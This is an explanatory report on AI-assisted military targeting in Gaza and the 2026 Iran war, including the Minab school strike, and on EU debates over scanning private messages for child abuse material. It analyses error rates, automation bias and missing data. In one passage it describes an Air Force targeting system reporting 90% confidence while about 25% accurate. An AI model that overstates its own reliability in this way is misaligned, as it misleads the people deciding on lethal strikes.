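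Some specialists in protecting civilians also see uses for AI. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit that campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, thinks it could help "militaries improve their track record on civilian casualties", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* Spink suggests using it to predict how a weapon would damage water or power systems, given the local terrain and building materials.

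The same article describes a tool that Palantir, a data company and major Pentagon contractor, demonstrated in 2025. When an officer proposes a target, the software searches a circle around it for schools, hospitals and homes. It always checks the No Strike List, a worldwide register of protected civilian sites. The user chooses the size of the circle, any other lists to search and how many times to run the check. Because the register can be out of date, an optional AI tool also looks for signs of civilians in recent photographs, social media posts and aid workers' reports. The officer accepts or rejects each finding.

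This version of the claim is believable because it describes a specific mistake and a way to catch it. But Palantir presented a demonstration, and the article gives no count of strikes the tool stopped.

David Deptula, a retired US general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told the magazine that delay can also lead to deaths. In 2015, planners fighting the Islamic State group in Syria told him that approving a target could take more than 45 days, because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Software that provided this assurance sooner would help the commander without endangering civilians. But Deptula doesn't expect such tools to be used in a war with China, where there could be tens of thousands of targets a day. If he is right, the wars with the most strikes would be fought without these checks.

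### How a target becomes a strike

Most of the systems now in use are decision-support systems, which recommend targets for a person to approve. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, an initiative the Pentagon founded in 2017, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. A typical strike goes through five steps:

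1. The system brings together satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence records. Image-recognition software marks objects that look like vehicles, launchers or military buildings.
2. The system nominates targets. It ranks them by priority and can suggest which weapon to use on each.
3. An officer approves or rejects each target. The officer is supposed to verify that it is military and judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
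4. A crew or a missile carries out the strike.
5. Analysts study new images to see whether the strike destroyed the target. They may also look for signs that it harmed civilians.

In August 2026 Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, published a visual report, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. In it, they accuse militaries of handing life-and-death decisions to flawed technologies. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, explained in a Democracy Now! interview of the same title that militaries connect several algorithms rather than using a single "killer robot". Each algorithm works from the previous one's output, including its mistakes. As a hypothetical example, if five algorithms in a row are each right 90% of the time and nobody catches their errors, all five will be right only 59% of the time.

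Real algorithms can do much worse than 90%. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in deserts, where the weather can abruptly change the landscape. Military Times describes an Air Force targeting system that was about 25% accurate but reported 90% confidence in its answers. Khlaaf puts the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30% to 60%, and says this makes using them little different from indiscriminate targeting. That goes too far, because the image recognition figures measure how often software labels an object correctly, and people may reject a wrong label before anyone attacks. With accuracy this low, much depends on the officer in the third step.

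Khlaaf expects that officer to accept whatever the software recommends, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. There is some evidence against this. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, describes an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on information from either human intelligence officers or a decision-support system. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from humans, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

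Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations. An officer in a fast campaign may have less time to be suspicious than people in an experiment. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, said a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. He also said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, counting targets it dismissed as well as those it chose. If 20 people split the work of checking that many decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

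### Safer strikes, and more of them

The humanitarian case for AI targeting is mostly about how many civilians each strike kills, but the total also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air force carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of three civilians each, or 300 in all. It then adopts an AI system that halves the deaths per strike. The system also finds targets so quickly that the air force carries out 500 strikes, which kill 750 civilians, two and a half times as many as before.

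If *N* is the number of strikes and *d* the average number of civilian deaths per strike, then

$$\text{civilian deaths}=N\times d$$

Halving *d* reduces the total only if *N* stays below twice its original value. In the example, the air force would have had to carry out fewer than 200 strikes.

All 500 strikes could be legal. The law of war lets armies attack military targets but doesn't require them to attack every one, and in practice they leave many alone, sometimes by choice. Houston Cantwell, a retired American general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about flying over an Afghan town in 2010 while fighters there fired on a US convoy. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings they were firing from, but he held back because civilians were nearby. A gunship with more suitable weapons dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later.

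Civilians are sometimes spared only because an army cannot find or process more targets. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that AI removes this accidental protection. They compare a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or more than 180 times as many. These figures are illustrative, and Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, but it seems plausible. The extra targets would also probably be less important, since an army normally attacks the most important ones first. Proportionality does little to limit the total, because officers apply it to one attack at a time and do not have to consider whether there have been too many attacks overall.

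Faster bombing might still save civilians by ending a war sooner, but it has not brought a quick end to the war in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still striking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. In July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war cannot disprove the idea, and this one might have lasted just as long without AI.

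### Gaza

Much of what outsiders know about AI targeting in Gaza comes from Israeli officers who spoke anonymously to journalists. They described two main systems. The Gospel produced potential targets, mainly buildings, so fast that officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory", according to Airwars. Lavender listed people it linked to Hamas or another armed group, and had marked 37,000 at one stage.

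The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which revealed Lavender in April 2024, reported that the army had checked several hundred of the system's names by hand and found about 90% to be correct. The magazine's sources said the army then allowed officers to use the list without examining the evidence behind each name. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

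One officer claimed to have spent 20 seconds on each target and to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to +972, officers mostly used this time to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The Israeli military denies much of this. In a statement the Guardian published in 2024, it said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine every target independently. The military also says its analysts make the final decision and comply with the law of armed conflict. A human may have approved each strike, as both sides say, but they disagree about how much that person checked. Outsiders would need the approval records to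 find out.

There is also evidence that AI increased the number of strikes. A Washington Post investigation, cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that the army used up a list of Hamas targets compiled over several years, then used AI tools to generate more and keep up the pace. Without those tools, the army might have slowed down or bombed on weaker intelligence.

The magazine says the army also raised the number of civilians it was willing to kill for each high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. According to +972, the limit was 15 to 20 even for junior fighters, and officers sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. People set these limits, and even a perfectly accurate algorithm working within them would have helped to kill many civilians.

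Language models can add errors. Khlaaf recounts an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of AI to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case the software confused a word for "payment" with one for a weapon's "payload", which put people on a target list before someone caught the mistake.

### The war in Iran

The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of bombing, or about one every minute and a half. O'Connor reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 13,000 in 38 days. According to Airwars, the campaign hit far more sites in its first days than any other recent American or Israeli campaign.

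Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, said that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. Maven helped select the targets, reportedly using Anthropic's language model Claude. But AI was only part of the reason the opening attack was so fast. Militaries prepare target lists long before a war, and the record that led to the war's most notorious strike was years old.

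The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based monitor, has counted more than 1,700 civilian deaths, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. For 13,000 targets, that is about 13 deaths per 100. The ratio is very rough, since the two figures may not cover the same period or the same attackers. Judging AI's effect would also require a similar figure for a campaign that didn't use it. But the ratio shows how a fairly low average can produce a high total across many targets.

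### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iran says at least 168 people died. President Trump initially blamed Iran for the strike.

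The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which were a lawful target, as Just Security explains. The school had once been part of the military compound, but by 2017 new walls separated it and it had its own entrances. A 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. American databases still listed the site as military.

At least one analyst noticed the change and logged it in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, so the people choosing targets never saw it. These details come from Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, in a partisan newsletter that summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The Los Angeles Times also reported the missed note, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In July, CNN's sources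 added that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before the war, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Reports about AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view. In September, Bloomberg described a larger role for AI, based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to its report, Maven had included the school among its recommended targets, and some Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much. Some reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did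 not do.

These accounts are mostly compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it. Maven then passed the site on as a target, and the staff had minutes for work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Erfan's headline is that the Pentagon blames AI, but the article describes three failures: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure.

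The school might also have been hit under a slower process without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the Minab site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. More time would have given them a better chance to compare the images, but nobody knows whether they would have done so.

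The missiles appear to have landed where their operators aimed them. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, points out that a strike is "precise" if it hits its intended target, even if that target is the wrong one. They argue that AI may produce more targets without identifying them more accurately. The law requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify a target beforehand. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

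Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its flaws, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that reviews the intelligence again and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). People who defend AI targeting on humanitarian grounds have promised this kind of check for years. Public information already showed that there was a school on the site, so software that looked for such information could plausibly have raised an alarm.

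Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such functions are often missing because armed forces seldom ask for them.

By late November 2026 the Pentagon had still not published the findings of its investigation. The full report could show what Maven displayed about the school, who reviewed the recommendation and how long they had.

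### The people whose job was to check

The United States had set up an office to catch mistakes like the one at Minab. In 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which set out how the Pentagon would reduce civilian casualties and built on the work of three predecessors from Trump's first term. Congress also required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to develop training and doctrine.

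Trump's second administration tried to close the centre, but that required Congress to change the law, so it cut the staff instead. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon reduced its civilian-harm workforce by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people department-wide, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

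Hegseth has been open about these priorities. PAX's *When algorithms go to war* recounts that he has called for "maximum lethality" and complained of "stupid rules of engagement". The Pentagon removed most of the people trained to check for civilians near targets while it was getting much faster at finding targets. Someone who thinks the old rules led to American deaths could defend the cuts on that basis, but could hardly defend them as a way to protect civilians.

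The cuts may not have changed what happened at Minab. Ten specialists could not have examined 1,000 targets in a day, and they might have missed the school. But they could have reviewed target lists in the weeks or years before, starting with military sites close to homes and schools. Such a review might have caught the error, because the entry was long-standing and a playground was visible on commercial satellite images.

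### Do people set the limit?

The main reply to critics of AI targeting is that people decide how much civilian harm to accept, and the software only carries out that decision. Gaza is strong evidence for this if reports are right that officers raised the limit on civilian deaths to 15 or more. Hegseth's cuts are also a human choice. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, but needs an institutional commitment to do so. On this view, commanders who care about civilians will use AI to find them, and removing the AI would not stop other commanders from killing them.

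The reply is right that a better algorithm cannot make a permissive limit strict, but it is incomplete because most limits apply to one strike. A rule that allows up to three expected deaths per strike allows up to 300 in a campaign of 100 strikes and 1,500 in a campaign of 500. AI can therefore raise the total by making more strikes possible, even if no commander changes the rule.

A limit on civilian deaths also depends on an estimate of how many civilians a strike will kill. If the software has no record of a school, that estimate may be close to zero, and even a strict commander could approve the strike in good faith.

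Companies have given a similar reply. The BBC asked Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, what would happen if commanders under time pressure told their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's output. Mosley called that "really a question for our military customers", who decide who makes each decision. Armies should set those rules, but a company also makes choices that affect the outcome, such as whether a warning about old data appears by default or only if the customer asks.

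Shereshevsky suggests changing the law so that the speed of targeting has less effect on total civilian harm. For strikes that rely on decision-support software, one option is to presume that an attack is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to permit such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that armies would argue over what counts as high value, and that a defender might exploit the rule by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

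### What data would settle it?

Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. The US military cannot always say which of its strikes used AI. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify them. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake.

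When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that the targeting had used AI, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the technology officer had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and says none examined the technology used to choose the target.

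Finding out whether AI targeting spares civilians would first require a record of every strike. It should state whether software nominated the target, how old the intelligence was, how long a person spent reviewing it, how many civilian deaths the planners expected and how many people died. Investigators would also need to look for deaths on the ground, because images from above can miss people under rubble. Researchers could then compare AI-assisted strikes with unassisted strikes of the same kind, in similar places and with similar weapons. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because commanders may use AI more often for hasty strikes, which are riskier anyway.

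Researchers could test the civilian-checking tools more quickly by using the more than 1,000 old assessments of reported civilian casualties that the Pentagon released to The New York Times in 2022. For each strike that killed civilians, they could give the software only the information available beforehand, then count how many strikes it flagged. They should also run it on strikes that harmed no civilians, to see how often it raises false alarms. If it flagged half of the strikes that killed civilians and only one in 50 of the others, the case for using it would be very strong.

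That test would measure only the harm per strike. The effect on the number of strikes is harder to measure, because nobody can rerun the Iran war without Maven. Researchers could compare how many targets each American command attacked before and after it adopted the system, allowing for the wars it was fighting at the time. Planners could also record when they dropped a lawful target for lack of staff or time, which would show how much restraint had come from limited capacity.

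Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons and civilian harm, argues that "imagined benefits for civilians in hypothetical scenarios" should not outweigh the harm people have actually suffered. That is a fair rule for deciding what to deploy now, but it isn't a reason to reject software that checks for civilians and passes a proper test, particularly if an army adopts it without increasing the number of strikes.

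## Does scanning private messages protect children?

Google, Meta, Microsoft and some other companies use software to scan their users' messages for images of child sexual abuse. Some also look for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust online to abuse them. The companies report what they find, and the reports go to police around the world. Supporters say this leads police to abused children and stops pictures of the abuse from circulating. The software finds a great deal of illegal material, but few police forces record which cases began with a scanned message, so it is much harder to establish how many children it has protected.

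This scanning, which officials often call voluntary, is voluntary only for the companies. A user can avoid it only by moving to another service, and someone who is wrongly flagged can lose an account or face a police investigation.

### How the software finds abuse

The most reliable technique is hash matching. Software converts each image into a numerical fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Nobody has to look at the picture to find a match, as PPC Land's *Google lost EU legal cover to scan for child abuse images* explains. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others still match after someone resizes or slightly edits the picture.

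One of the main lists comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit to which American companies must report any abuse material they become aware of. Its analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

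Hash matching makes few mistakes. In 2024 Google's reviewers rejected only 10 of the 1,834 items flagged in the EU, or 0.54%, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), an official evaluation of voluntary scanning. But the technique detects only pictures that someone has already found and checked. It misses newly taken pictures, which may show a child who is still in danger, and new images made with AI. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

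To find new images, companies use classifiers, which are models trained on examples to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Unlike matching fingerprints, this can require estimating whether a person is 17 or 19, and the classifier has no information about why someone took the picture.

Grooming is even harder to detect. The software looks for patterns in text, such as requests for secrecy or photographs, but two teenagers who are dating may send similar messages. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, uses software to detect new images and grooming. Its moderators took no action on 13% of the cases the software flagged in 2024, down from 20% in 2023.

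Companies calculate error rates in different ways. Meta counts an error only when it reverses a decision, usually because a user has appealed. That gives a rate of 0.12% for 2024, but it leaves out people who had a good case and did not pursue an appeal.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common abuse material is on each service. Microsoft checked 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or fewer than three in a million. If a classifier checked the same items, caught all 26,000 and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless items, it would produce about 960,000 wrong flags, or 37 for every correct one. The true share of abuse material is probably higher, since Microsoft's count omits whatever its software missed, but it would have to be many times higher for most flags to be correct. A company can set its classifier to flag only the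 most obvious cases, but it will then miss more real abuse.

Human reviewers catch many of the errors, but not all. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google's cloud storage, where a classifier flagged them. Google closed his account, which held years of email and photographs, and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, as Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in August 2022. The classifier had correctly detected a picture of a naked child, but it had no information about the nurse's request. Google's appeal process could have taken that request into account, but it did not help him. In 2024, 216 users in the EU appealed to Google against a suspension, and it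 restored 19 accounts.

### Scanning encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company carrying the message cannot read it, so its servers cannot check the contents against a list. A scan therefore has to run on the user's own phone or computer, before the message is encrypted or after it is decrypted. This is called client-side scanning.

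The IWF recommends a version called upload prevention, in which the device checks a picture against the list of known images and blocks a match before sending it. The charity's *EU Failure on Child Safety* compares this to malware detection and says it leaves the encryption untouched. The encryption does stay intact, but a virus scanner protects the phone's owner, who can usually turn it off, while upload prevention would stop an owner from sending a picture they wanted to send.

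*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, describes a 2021 paper in which cryptographers and security experts objected that client-side scanning is effectively mass interception carried out on people's own devices. One worry is function creep, because matching software works equally well on any list of images and a government could order a company to add political cartoons. The IWF replies that its tools have a strictly defined purpose and that any other use would have legal consequences. This legal safeguard is real in a country with independent courts, but the software doesn't enforce it, and the same phones are sold in countries without such courts.

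The benefits and risks of scanning depend largely on what happens after a match. Only blocking the picture would keep it from spreading without exposing anyone to a false accusation, but it would not lead police to the sender. Reporting the sender as well could do that, but it would mean using people's own phones to report them.

Apple tried to design a careful version of the second kind. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple's staff could view the matching pictures only after an account had about 30 of them, and Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the matching software from Apple's system and produced different pictures that it treated as matches. Privacy groups warned that governments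 would demand additions to the list. Apple said it would refuse such demands, but it postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

Apple kept a different feature, Communication Safety, which is meant to stop children from sending and receiving nude pictures. A reader quoted by Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, contrasts this with scanning to catch adults who share abuse images. The feature warns the child and does not report anyone to the police, so a mistake does little damage, but it also does nothing about adults who trade abuse images.

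### What the reports lead to

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Companies sent more than 99% of the reports. NCMEC marked over 53,000 as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. About 1.4 million reports concerned adults enticing children online, and in more than 800 of these the offender had travelled to meet the child. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Stopping the copies benefits survivors even when it leads to no arrest.

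These totals are a poor measure of how many children are protected. They cover public posts and stored files as well as private messages. Amazon sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in AI training data, and those reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. NCMEC classed more than 4.5 million reports as informational, either because the company had supplied too little information or because the image had gone viral and many people had already reported it.

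Police also receive many reports of things that are not crimes. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received about 205,000 reports from NCMEC in 2024. According to Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026), only slightly more than half of the reports the BKA receives are relevant under criminal law. A picture can break a company's rules or American law without breaking German law, so the rest are not necessarily software errors. But in each case a company has passed someone's private material to the police of another country. The useful reports do help police find suspects. Heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the BKA's president, Holger Münch, said police currently identify a suspect from 75% of leads.

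Minors make up almost half of the suspects in German cases involving sexual images of teenagers, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a release by the interior ministry, the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the commissioner for child abuse. Many had filmed themselves or forwarded a picture without realising it might be a crime. A scan that finds such a picture may stop it from spreading through a school, but it may also turn the child it was meant to protect into a suspect.

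A report also helps only if someone acts on it. In 2023 Swedish police ran a national operation to work through NCMEC reports they had not prioritized, some from 2018. If officers already have more reports than they can read, extra low-quality ones could delay urgent cases.

The European Commission asked member states how many children they had identified thanks to scanning. Most of their answers can't be used to measure this. Germany's total of 19,344 for 2024, for example, includes cases with no connection to the internet. But Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, and Denmark left out children found by other means. The table lists the Austrian and Danish figures beside the number of reports about the whole EU.

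| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC reports about the EU | 1,503,431 | 1,343,857 | 950,817 |
| Of these, from chat, messaging or email | 1,015,200 | 831,700 | 344,200 |
| Children identified in Denmark | 132 | 57 | 105 |
| Children identified in Austria | 6 | 13 | 6 |

In 2024 Denmark recorded 10,918 reports, opened 2,097 cases and identified 105 children, or about one for every 100 reports. Austria recorded 18,276 reports and identified six children, or about one for every 3,000. The gap could reflect different ways of counting, or Danish police may be much more effective at using reports to identify children.

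Both ratios probably understate the benefit. The child in a picture may live in another country, or police may have identified them years ago. A man caught with old pictures may also be abusing a child whom nobody has photographed.

According to NCMEC, reports from messaging services fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, partly because services adopted end-to-end encryption. A matching fall in the number of children identified would be good evidence that scanning messages had been protecting them. The Danish and Austrian figures show no such fall, but they are far too small to rule one out, and other countries' records are worse. For example, NCMEC counted 16,737 reports about Greece in 2024, but Greece told the Commission it had received 123.

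EU rules required the Commission to assess whether the scanning is proportionate. The Commission wrote that the "available data are insufficient" to do so, in a passage quoted by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a prominent opponent of scanning (Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*). It had already found large gaps in the data in its first evaluation, in 2023. Breyer fairly treats the lack of data as a failure to show that scanning works, though it is not evidence that scanning doesn't work. After two evaluations, governments have had plenty of time to start recording, for each child they identify, whether a report led to the child, which technique produced the report and whether it came from a private message.

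### The European exemption and its lapse

EU privacy law forbids companies from monitoring messages without their users' consent. In December 2020 it began to apply to messaging apps and webmail, and companies were unsure whether they could keep scanning. The number of NCMEC reports about EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that let companies scan voluntarily. It was supposed to last three years, but the EU extended it until 3 April 2026 because there was still no permanent law.

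On 19 December 2025 the Commission proposed another extension of the exemption. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for an extension on much narrower terms. Companies could search only for known images and for material flagged by a user or specialist organisation. They could scan only the messages of people or groups whom a judicial authority had identified as reasonably suspected of a connection to abuse material, and could not scan encrypted messages. The lead negotiator, Birgit Sippel, said these limits would help the exemption "withstand judicial scrutiny" (European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*).

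EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes mass scanning, reports in *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) that the member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, refused these safeguards and the talks collapsed. On 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules* (2026) quotes the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, calling this "a serious setback for the protection of our children", and the IWF's head, Kerry Smith, saying that proven detection tools would be "forced offline". Many of those who voted no had supported targeted scanning earlier in the month, so the vote was mainly a rejection of scanning people who are not under suspicion, but its immediate effect was to leave no exemption at all.

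The exemption lapsed in early April, which allowed a before-and-after comparison. The BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports, but Meister found that the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month in June. The number had dropped slightly, but it often fluctuates, and the BKA said it could not establish a concrete link to the lapse.

Reports held up because the largest companies kept scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had said publicly that they would continue, and they relied on other legal grounds, such as their own terms of service. The 2026 lapse therefore shows what happens when companies lose a legal exemption but keep scanning. The fall in 2020 is better evidence about the effect of scanning, and it suggests that far fewer reports reach the police without it. Neither episode shows how the number of children rescued changed. The IWF still cites the 58% fall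 from 2020 when it warns about the 2026 lapse, and gives no figure for 2026.

A few months of German figures are not enough to support Meister's conclusion that the exemption is unnecessary. Smaller companies may be less willing to take a legal risk, and a court could decide that the big companies' other legal grounds for scanning are invalid. EDRi argues that even the exemption gave only an "illusion of legal certainty", because companies still needed a basis for scanning under general data protection law. It says that, for this reason, the German government advised German providers not to scan.

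Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, then encouraged the governments to bring the extension back for another vote. At this stage the text would pass unless an absolute majority of all members, or 361 of 720, voted to reject or change it. In July, 314 members voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejecting it. More than 100 members were absent, which had the same effect as voting against rejection. Most of those voting also backed amendments to limit scanning to suspects and to ban searches for new images and grooming, but these fell short of an absolute majority too, according to EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026). Parliament did pass amendments that protect encrypted messages, including from client-side scanning.

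The EU adopted the new exemption on 23 July, as CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reported. It took effect on 31 July and lasts until 3 April 2028.

### The fight over a permanent law

The Commission proposed a permanent regulation in May 2022. The original version would have let authorities order companies to scan even encrypted messages. Parliament rejected this, and so did the governments after years of argument. In 2026 the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. They have not agreed on scanning everything else, and a sixth round of talks in late September ended without a deal on private chats, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

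According to a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine governments want companies to be able to search permanently for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament's negotiators, it says, want searches only for known images, aimed at particular users and approved by a judge. One negotiator, Markéta Gregorová, told Rudl (2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*) that courts would strike down any text permitting mass surveillance. The cable also says that the Irish government, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, was considering bypassing the negotiators and approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups. Ireland denied having contacted the leaders.

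ECLAG, a coalition of children's rights organisations, has a good reply to Parliament in its *Briefing note on the proposed CSAR* (2025). A judge can already authorise surveillance of a suspect, so targeted scanning would add little, and it cannot find an abuser whom nobody suspects. ECLAG also argues that lists of known images exist only because someone detected those images when they were new, and that detecting grooming can prevent abuse.

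But the searches most likely to find a child who is in danger now also make the most mistakes. Hash matching could run on millions of people's messages with few false accusations, though it would still examine the messages of people who have done nothing wrong. Adding classifiers and text analysis would produce more mistaken flags like the one that led to the San Francisco father losing his account. A compromise might allow hash matching for everyone and limit the other techniques to accounts that children use or cases with some prior suspicion. People who consider any untargeted search of private messages unlawful would still object.

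Some measures avoid this conflict. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets young people create a hash of a nude picture of themselves, which participating platforms can use to find and remove copies. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests covering over 273,000 images and videos. Because the person in the picture starts the process, the service does not require surveillance of potential victims, but it depends on the child knowing that the picture exists and might spread.

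In early December the agreement on encryption looked less secure. According to another leaked document, Ireland proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning (Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon untargeted scanning (Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). But the IWF told the Irish government that children would be at risk unless negotiators reached an agreement "without delay" (O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next round of talks is due on 8 December. If those talks fail, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages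 under the temporary exemption until April 2028.

### The lost evidence from Syria

Platforms use similar techniques to protect the public from extremist content, and their errors have hurt victims of war. Syrians uploaded huge numbers of videos of air strikes, chemical attacks and executions to YouTube, often because no foreign journalist could reach the place. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and within weeks it had removed thousands of videos documenting the war, according to a New York Times report that August. YouTube restored some of them after complaints.

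The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves such footage for investigators, had copied nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos by June 2020. About 21% were no longer available on the platform, according to a Human Rights Watch report published that year. Software did not remove all of these, since some uploaders delete their own videos, sometimes out of fear. The Archive still has its copies, but nobody can count the videos that disappeared before anyone could save them, which are the worse loss.

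Matching files by digital fingerprint works well for child abuse images because they are illegal almost regardless of who has them or why. But the same execution video can be propaganda when the killers post it and evidence when a human rights group does. Improving image recognition would not distinguish these uses without information about who posted the video and why.

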